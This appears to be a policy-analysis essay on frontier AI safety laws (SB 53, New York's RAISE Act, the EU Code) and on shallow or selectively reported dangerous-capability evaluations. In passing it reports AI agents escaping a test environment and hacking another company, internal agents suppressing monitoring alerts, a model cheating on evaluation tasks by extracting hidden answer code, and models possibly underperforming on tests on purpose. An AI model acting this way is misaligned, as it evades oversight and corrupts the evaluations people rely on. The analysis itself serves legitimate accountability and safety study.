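CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that gave the state transparency rather than regulatory control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that a July 2025 committee version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The final law does not require them.

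The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers whose models exceed the computing threshold and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The quotations in this table are from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Duty | Operative words | Would a shallow but truthful report breach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | Only if the framework promised deeper testing |
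| Transparency report for each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and "the results of those assessments" | No |
| Confidential filing with the state, normally every three months | "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" | No |
| Honesty | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management | Possibly, if the report gives a misleading impression |

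The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice in their transparency reports.

The honesty rule has the best chance of covering a shallow test. Suppose a team spends an afternoon on elicitation and truthfully reports that the model scored below the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that the report is misleading because it implies a serious attempt. For a defense, the developer would have to show both that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement "was reasonable under the circumstances". A team that knew a standard method would raise the score but didn't use it would struggle to show that its conclusion was reasonable. No court has yet tested this reading.

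A developer takes a bigger risk by leaving out a bad result than by testing weakly. It has to summarize the result of any assessment it ran under its framework, so leaving out a whole assessment would probably be a breach. It could still leave out the worst of several runs, since a summary has to omit something.

SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, but it may not help the people who know most about a weak test. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who knows that her team barely tried may not have reasonable cause to believe either. The weak test may be legal, and without a better one she can't tell whether the model is dangerous. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that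 late amendments narrowed who is eligible. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, those amendments removed contractors. Companies may well hire outside specialists as contractors to write or grade their tests.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that this limit applies to each violation and that only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, a rate at which the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes.

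### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. According to ARI, it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a developer that published a shallow but truthful report could have faced legal trouble, because a court might have found the testing behind it unreasonable.

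Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies must publish a framework and follow it, so in New York, too, a shallow report is probably a breach only if the company promised a better one in its framework or the report is misleading.

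The EU's Code of Practice is different because it regulates the testing as well as the report. It requires scientific and technical rigor, and elicitation must be "state of the art." A developer that spent only an afternoon on prompts would therefore breach the Code even if its report said so, though the AI Office would still have to show that the method fell short.

A developer that falls short of the Code could also try to show that it met the AI Act by other means. If it can't, the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

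### What a weak report is good for

A shallow report may contain almost no information about whether a model is dangerous, but it is still a record that readers can compare with last year's version, a rival's report, or what happens after the release.

Much of Gallagher's criticism of the companies depends on such records. Because xAI had published its limit on dishonesty, she could show that the company had ignored it. If xAI had kept its rules private, outsiders would have seen a bad benchmark score without knowing that the company had broken a promise.

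Disclosure laws also reach companies that would rather publish little. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Lawfare makes the same point, citing xAI as a laggard. For a company that published nothing before, even a theatrical report is an improvement, unless readers take it as proof of safety.

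A lawsuit filed in November 2026 shows how a state can use a company's own publications against it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

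The suit is weaker evidence for SB 53 itself. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and news coverage mentions no claim under the disclosure law. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). His office also complains that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about similar incidents, so the public record evidently left out a good deal. A company may also become less candid in its reports after seeing earlier ones quoted in a complaint.

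SB 53's incident reports may not have covered the attack. CalMatters notes that most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or other catastrophic harm. A law meant to generate evidence could therefore miss some of the incidents that have most worried the public.

### When paperwork replaces testing

Supporters also worry that a more demanding law would produce more theater. Every required section takes time to write, and often only the evaluator who would otherwise be testing the model can write it. The Reason Foundation fears that even SB 53's reports will become a formality, with companies filing data that "checks the box" and adds nothing to anyone's understanding. Its main example is the summaries of risk from internal use, which companies normally file every quarter.

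Nobody has measured how much evaluation time these laws take up. SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule for its filings, and companies this large can hire people to write the filings. The worry about lost time is more serious for a standard like STREAM, which has up to 28 criteria for each test. A report on 20 benchmarks could need several hundred answers, and a team might drop a useful but messy test to avoid documenting it. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by asking for raw records that the team already keeps.

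### Why a thin document is safer

Any law that holds a company to its own document gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose a framework contains 20 specific promises, and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the company has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. With two promises, the chance falls to about 10%. The company can therefore reduce its legal risk by deleting the other 18, without changing how it tests anything.

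Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. Gallagher considers the framework significantly thinner than the policy. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
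| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's stated purpose | To set out what it thinks best practice should be | To comply with SB 53 and other regulation |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Anthropic must comply with it under SB 53 |
| When a model reaches a dangerous level | Originally, specified safeguards or a pause; Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026 | Risk tiers, with no binding safeguards in Gallagher's reading |
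| Changing it | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides, but must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days |

Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe the practices the company believes in, even where they go beyond the law or differ from it. This motive is reasonable, because a company that faces a penalty for missing any target in a document will leave its ambitious targets out, and a separate voluntary policy gives it somewhere to put them. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, which doesn't require a company to submit its most detailed policy.

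Even so, the arrangement defeats much of the law's purpose. Supporters of disclosure want to hold companies to their published commitments, but the more detailed commitments are in the document that SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to follow. Keeping the policy voluntary didn't preserve its strongest promise, the commitment to pause, either. When Anthropic dropped that commitment, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

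SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would take a legal risk if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy. It can still abandon a promise if it does so openly.

### Who checks the promises

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that it has no systematic check on compliance, so the state has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also points out that a company could satisfy the law by writing, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent".

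Detection matters because a fine alone may not deter a developer that is unlikely to be caught skipping work it promised. As a rough example, six researchers working full-time for eight weeks would cost about $384,000 (1,920 hours at $200 an hour). If a developer skipped that work and had a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most $100,000, which is less than the work would cost. The 10% is invented, and a scandal could cost far more than the fine.

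When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog couldn't take the question to court, because SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue over a breach of its disclosure rules.

Singer and colleagues would reply that verification was always part of the plan. They write that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. On this view, a state that demands systematic checks before it has enough competent assessors will get more audits that are only a formality, and publishing the frameworks first gives those assessors something to evaluate. ARI partly agrees, since it suggests that agencies could build minimum standards from the best practices in companies' own commitments.

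This reply is convincing only if the verification takes place. California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and in November a panel of experts advised the state to go much further. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

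The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. The panel suggests that the state's standards refer to national and international ones. For dangerous capability tests, the available standards, like NIST's draft, are still mostly about process, so a baseline that borrowed from them could again leave developers to choose their own tests.

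## Whether complete-looking reports hide shallow elicitation

Results from 2026 show that the test setup can affect a score as much as the model does, so it matters that developers can choose how they test.

### How far the setup moves a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups and published both results on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the second setup, where features OpenAI designed for its own models carry hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model still scored 96.7% in the second setup with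 its reasoning effort set to "none".

If a policy had set a threshold at 80%, Astra would have been below it in one setup and far above it in the other. Increasing reasoning effort within a setup didn't always improve the score. In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none" but only 17.5% at "low".

OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. The score puzzled its staff because the model had done well at much harder things, so they read through the model's attempts. They found that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the history grew long. Fixing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

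OpenAI investigated that score because it was unexpectedly low on a test where the company wanted to do well. On a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a low score lets the release go ahead, so the company has much less reason to check the transcripts for what went wrong.

How testers score a run can matter just as much. METR (2026) used a set of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

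| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement, so its test couldn't settle whether the model reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. METR still judged that the model fell short, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

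ARC-AGI-3 and METR's task suite are not dangerous capability tests in the usual sense. Neither case is documentation theater, because ARC Prize labels its two setups and METR published all three estimates. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed its post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

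Even so, people who repeated the numbers left out the test conditions. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different setups. Astra's like-for-like figure was 62.7%. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

Effects this large also appear in older models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

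### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of developers' reports on tests of dangerous capabilities. They used STREAM to grade three of the most detailed reports available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies hadn't written them to satisfy it.

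The researchers graded each benchmark in a report separately, except for the criteria on interpreting results, which they applied once per report. Then they recorded the best grade that any of the three companies had earned on each criterion. (STREAM's 28 criteria include alternatives for different kinds of test, which leaves 23 for this count.)

Together, the best parts of the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

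None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. These criteria included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in enough detail, and stating concretely which results would have changed the conclusion. A basic list of methods is enough to earn the lower grade for elicitation, but no report earned it.

This makes the 2025 reports an awkward example of documentation theater. They may have looked thorough to a casual reader, but anyone using a checklist would have found the section on elicitation nearly empty. The reports show that outsiders couldn't tell how hard the companies had tried to elicit capabilities, but they don't show whether a developer would fill in that section truthfully and still test weakly.

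One omission, the lack of human expert scores, made a real difference to how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six benchmarks. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores that other researchers had already published, the model beat the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

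### What the virology test hid

In the earlier virology example, o3 and o1 both scored 59% in the easier format, but in the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The easier format hid the difference between the two models, but it didn't make either look weak, since both scored lower in the harder one. Comparing o3's 59% with a fixed threshold therefore wouldn't have underestimated it. But someone who reasoned that o3 was safe to release because o1 was, and o3 was no better at virology, would have missed an improvement of about a quarter (44/35 = 1.26).

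Developers use comparisons of this kind. Anthropic, for example, supported its conclusion about one of its 2025 models partly by noting that it was less capable than another model. This argument works only if the test can still detect differences in capability between the models.

The change of format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

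### Scores that other testers beat

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, assessed the same generation of reports more harshly in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he used three main examples to argue that the companies were under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

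The clearest example comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of it, slightly above the previous version's 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from that previous version on the same tasks. The gap between the two teams' scores for the same model was therefore ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic stated that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that the gap between the teams was due to Anthropic's worse elicitation, but he allowed that there might be a good reason for it.

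Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt by the model. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. An attacker or a research team can usually try more than once and keep the best answer, so the second score is probably closer to what the model could do for them. DeepMind made this correction itself, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted a low number.

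Stein-Perlman's third example is Meta's set of cybersecurity tests, on which other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. He objected that Meta had drawn a reassuring conclusion from tests that couldn't support it, though he didn't think the model was dangerous. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so a wish to clear its own product for release can't explain Meta's weak elicitation.

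He also called his examples "cherry-picked" and thought systematic analysis was impossible with public information. The examples show that weak elicitation happened at leading companies, but not how often.

His main complaint was about how the companies reasoned from test results to conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, but it didn't explain why these results put the model below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons without making clear which tests the conclusion depended on. In its previous report, Anthropic had called one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It used the benchmark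 again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

Reed and colleagues used a different method and found the same gap: none of the three reports they examined stated what would have changed its conclusion. They were more charitable about the cause. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, so both had part of what was missing.

Some readers disagreed with Stein-Perlman about how much the weaknesses in companies' eval reports matter. In the comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, one argued that Anthropic's high thresholds were defensible because real projects require long-term memory and continuous learning, which the tests don't, so a model can do very well on the tests and still be of limited use to an attacker. But the same reader couldn't see why Anthropic then treated one of its two new models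 as possibly dangerous and the other as safe. Stein-Perlman doubted that better tests would change much, since he didn't expect the results to affect companies' decisions in practice.

### What had changed by 2026

By 2026, several developers had stopped claiming that their best models were below the thresholds Stein-Perlman wrote about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Meta found that Muse Spark, before safeguards, met the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but required strong protections anyway.

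A weak test of a dangerous capability matters much less once the developer has accepted that the model has it and added safeguards. Shallow elicitation can still do harm at thresholds that developers say their models haven't reached, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Anthropic's threshold for the ability to help create novel biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collected what nine companies had disclosed about their elicitation by June 3, 2026. A panel of independent experts then graded the companies' risk assessments as a whole, including other areas such as outside testing.

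| Company and model | Elicitation methods the company disclosed | Grade for risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended thinking, biology and search tools, versions trained not to refuse, ten trials per challenge on a cyber benchmark | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Up to 12 attempts per cyber challenge, computers with attack tools installed, a version with fewer refusals for outside testers | C+ |
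| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A mode with extra reasoning; tools and multi-turn questioning in a report on an earlier model | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 1 to 30 attempts per cyber challenge, biology tools, a version with fewer refusals | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | A version without safeguards | D- |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None | F |

The four companies at the top of the table now disclose more than Reed and colleagues found in 2025. Cyber tests now commonly allow several attempts per task, which addresses one of Stein-Perlman's complaints, but OpenAI still allowed only one attempt on a test built from 20 of its own research bottlenecks. Human baselines have also improved. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD-holding experts on one biology test and 12 on another.

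Most of these disclosures are still lists of methods. Meta's is more useful in one respect, because it gives scores for between 1 and 30 attempts, which show whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. Meta also ran its sensitive biology tests without outside tools and described the results as a lower-bound estimate.

Google DeepMind's cyber tests show why a list of elicitation methods can mislead. The company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without its extra-reasoning mode and disclosed both results. The model did significantly worse with the mode on. A report that gave only that result would have sounded like strong elicitation, because it used the most powerful reasoning mode, but it would have understated the model's cyber capabilities.

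Anthropic no longer bases its conclusion about automated AI research on benchmark scores. It considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and its responsible scaling officer judges whether the model could replace the company's researchers, especially senior ones. This may be sensible, since many benchmarks are now too easy for current models. But a standard that requires the details of every benchmark would then produce documentation of tests that didn't determine the conclusion, which would rest instead on one official's observations of work at the company.

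Human uplift trials have become scarcer. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute reviewed, although Anthropic had run two for the previous version of Claude Opus.

The Index can't establish whether the testing was good, because its elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A company that described excellent elicitation but did very little of it would probably do well on this indicator.

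Outsiders who examined 2026 reports more closely had a similar difficulty. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Even a careful outsider with the full report therefore couldn't reproduce those results. The analysis also noted that such dependence was common across the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some points.

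The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, with its questions about the model's budget, came closest to catching shallow elicitation in a 2026 report.

Some developers have also admitted to weak elicitation. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of an Anthropic report, quotes the company calling its model "clearly under-elicited" on a test of whether it could carry out rare harmful actions without being caught. Anthropic added that this undermined its confidence in the result. The critique rightly treats the admission as alarming evidence about the test, but disclosing the problem is the opposite of documentation theater because readers learn how little to trust the score.

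### Deadlines, secrets and immature methods

Weak elicitation and thin reporting have several possible causes besides a wish to satisfy readers cheaply. Each would leave different traces.

Teams may run out of time, since Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test under significant time pressure before a release. But a deadline should limit all the tests, including the coding and mathematics benchmarks that the company advertises. If those benchmarks got custom tools and dozens of attempts while the biology test got one standard prompt, the deadline isn't a good explanation. A company that ran out of time could also repeat the tests after the release and publish higher scores. If it never does, even for a model that stays on sale for months, lack of time is a weak explanation.

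Secrecy is a better explanation for some omissions than for others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts could reveal hazardous information, and suggests removing sensitive details or restricting who can read them. This could easily justify withholding the prompts that got a model to discuss a pathogen. It is much harder to see the hazard in the number of attempts or the hours of staff time. Secrecy can't explain why Google DeepMind left out human scores that anyone could already look up. (Even a sample question needn't be secret, since OpenAI published one in 2024 with the sensitive parts removed.)

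A developer with a genuine secret can still publish an attestation. If it also refuses to do that, the secrecy is probably protecting something other than the public, perhaps a commercial advantage. That is a real interest, but it doesn't give a regulator a reason to accept the gap.

Immature methods are the strongest alternative explanation to theater. METR had no release of its own at stake, put considerable effort into GPT-5.6 Sol, and still got estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, *Frontier Lag* audited 4,766 academic papers that tested language models and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on an index of AI capabilities at the time of testing. Part of that gap comes from slow publication and limited access to models, but it suggests that weak elicitation is common even among testers who don't benefit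 from a low score.

The models may add to the problem. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argued in 2026 that tests of covert abilities, such as evading a company's monitoring, are less reliable than developers claim. It gave under-elicitation as one plausible reason. Models also probably recognize that they are being tested and might do badly on purpose, so an honest team could work hard and still report a score that is far too low.

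Developers partly rely on this explanation themselves. OpenAI wrote in its report on o3 that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". That warning is fair, but a developer that also concludes that its model is below a threshold needs a further argument, such as a reason to think that better elicitation would add only a few points.

The field's immaturity excuses shallow elicitation only if nobody could have done better at the time. In the RE-Bench case, METR had already scored more than twice as high with the same model, so better methods probably existed, unless the two teams' setups measured different things. Anthropic could have settled this by running the same model in both setups. For the virology test, by contrast, the better format hadn't been published when OpenAI wrote its report.

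The most informative evidence would come from an independent team repeating a large random sample of a company's tests, including both dangerous capability tests and the benchmarks the company advertises, with the same effort to raise each score. If methods or deadlines were the only problem, both kinds of score should rise by similar amounts, allowing for how hard each test is. Much larger gains on the dangerous capability tests would suggest that the company tried less hard where it preferred a low score. It may have done so deliberately, or because nobody questioned the low scores.

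An investigator could also check whether reported scores cluster just below the thresholds, as the invented pollution readings in Gujarat did just below the legal limit. For now, this check would rarely be possible because developers' thresholds are seldom quantitative, according to the Future of Life Institute.

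## Whether unfavorable results are omitted or explained away

A developer with excellent tests can still avoid acting on their results. It can skip a test it expects to go badly, keep a bad result private, declare that a threshold doesn't apply to the model, or change the threshold or the consequences of crossing it. A developer can also do any of these for innocent reasons.

| Move | What outsiders can usually see | Possible innocent explanation |
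| --- | --- | --- |
| Not testing | A new model with no matching test in its report | An earlier model's results still apply |
| Not publishing | Nothing | The test was broken, or the details would help attackers |
| Declaring a threshold inapplicable | The rule, the result and the release | The developer worded the rule badly |
| Changing the threshold | The old policy and the new one | The old threshold was a mistake |

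### Why outsiders rarely find unpublished results

A report that omits a test looks the same as one from a developer that never ran the test. An outsider can notice the omission only by learning of the test from another source, perhaps an employee.

Omitted results are easier to spot when the field expects a standard set of tests. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four. Those benchmarks were public, so anyone with access to the model could check by running them. Outsiders usually can't do this with dangerous capability tests, which often use private questions.

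A developer can also publish its data and explain away the result. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, a task it divided into five stages. By Chan's account, experts with GPT-4 did better at all five, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and applied a standard correction for running several tests at once. This made the significance threshold five times as strict, and OpenAI reported no significant effect.

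Chan argued that the correction was wrong because the stages were parts of one task. If OpenAI chose the correction before seeing the data, that was an ordinary but debatable decision, but choosing it afterwards would in effect have changed the threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy condition

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the table row for models with "High" cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row has separate columns for risks and safeguards. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. According to the risk column, a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, could get past OpenAI's own controls.

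OpenAI reads the autonomy condition as applying to the safeguards too. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

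The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. A second table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with any High capability. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough to trigger the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger them.

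The framework also counts against OpenAI because it lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should first accept that the requirement applies, then argue in a formal Safeguards Report that the model isn't autonomous enough to cause the harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would then assess the evidence. By making autonomy a precondition for the requirement, OpenAI avoided making that case in a Safeguards Report.

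The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" after it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor. American government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a set designed to test multi-stage cyber operations.

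OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and it resolved the doubt in favor of fewer safeguards. It had resolved doubt about the cybersecurity rating itself in the opposite direction, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that rating out.

In this case, OpenAI declared a requirement inapplicable and promised to rewrite it, but the case doesn't show that the company skipped a test or hid a result. OpenAI published the high cyber scores and admitted that it reviewed its internal use of the model only after the fact, so its monitoring couldn't prevent harm.

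The case also doesn't prove that OpenAI broke California's law. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. There, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering situations where its practices go beyond the law, so a breach of one document might not be a breach of the other.

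The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use. The attack made the risk in the disputed row much less hypothetical, but it doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, because it came five months after that model's release.

### Deep Think and an earlier model's results

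On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini mode that reasons for longer before answering. IT Brief UK reported that Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, and that researchers and companies could apply for early access. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

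Google's documents partly support both answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the older model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, and that tests with the Deep Think mode of the time gave consistent results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers the February update and describes tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding and science, but none for dangerous capabilities.

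Relying on an earlier model's results can be reasonable. Google DeepMind relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash was less capable. But the updated Deep Think was apparently much more capable than the earlier model whose results Google DeepMind used for it.

Google also argues that its tests of one model can cover somewhat stronger ones. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. But in cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set (it solved none of 13 in a newer set), so the assumption couldn't cover a stronger model in that area.

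A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported a full evaluation of the model "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which it reached no critical level. The average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance. The model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no other model had consistently solved.

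Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that people therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's tests. Her inference is plausible but unproven. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so the spokesperson's first answer may have been loosely true.

If Google's second answer was accurate, it had tested the update but left the results unpublished at launch, possibly for only a week. The public record doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests, and it gives no sign that the unpublished results were bad. If Google published the date of each test, readers could see which ones it had finished by February 12, and that would settle much of the dispute.

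### Grok and the 50% limit

xAI's case requires less interpretation. The model that it released despite a score of 71.9% on the MASK test of lying was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI considered exempt from its 50% limit because it was for coding. Gallagher's description of the rule includes no exemption for coding models. She argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on a user's behalf.

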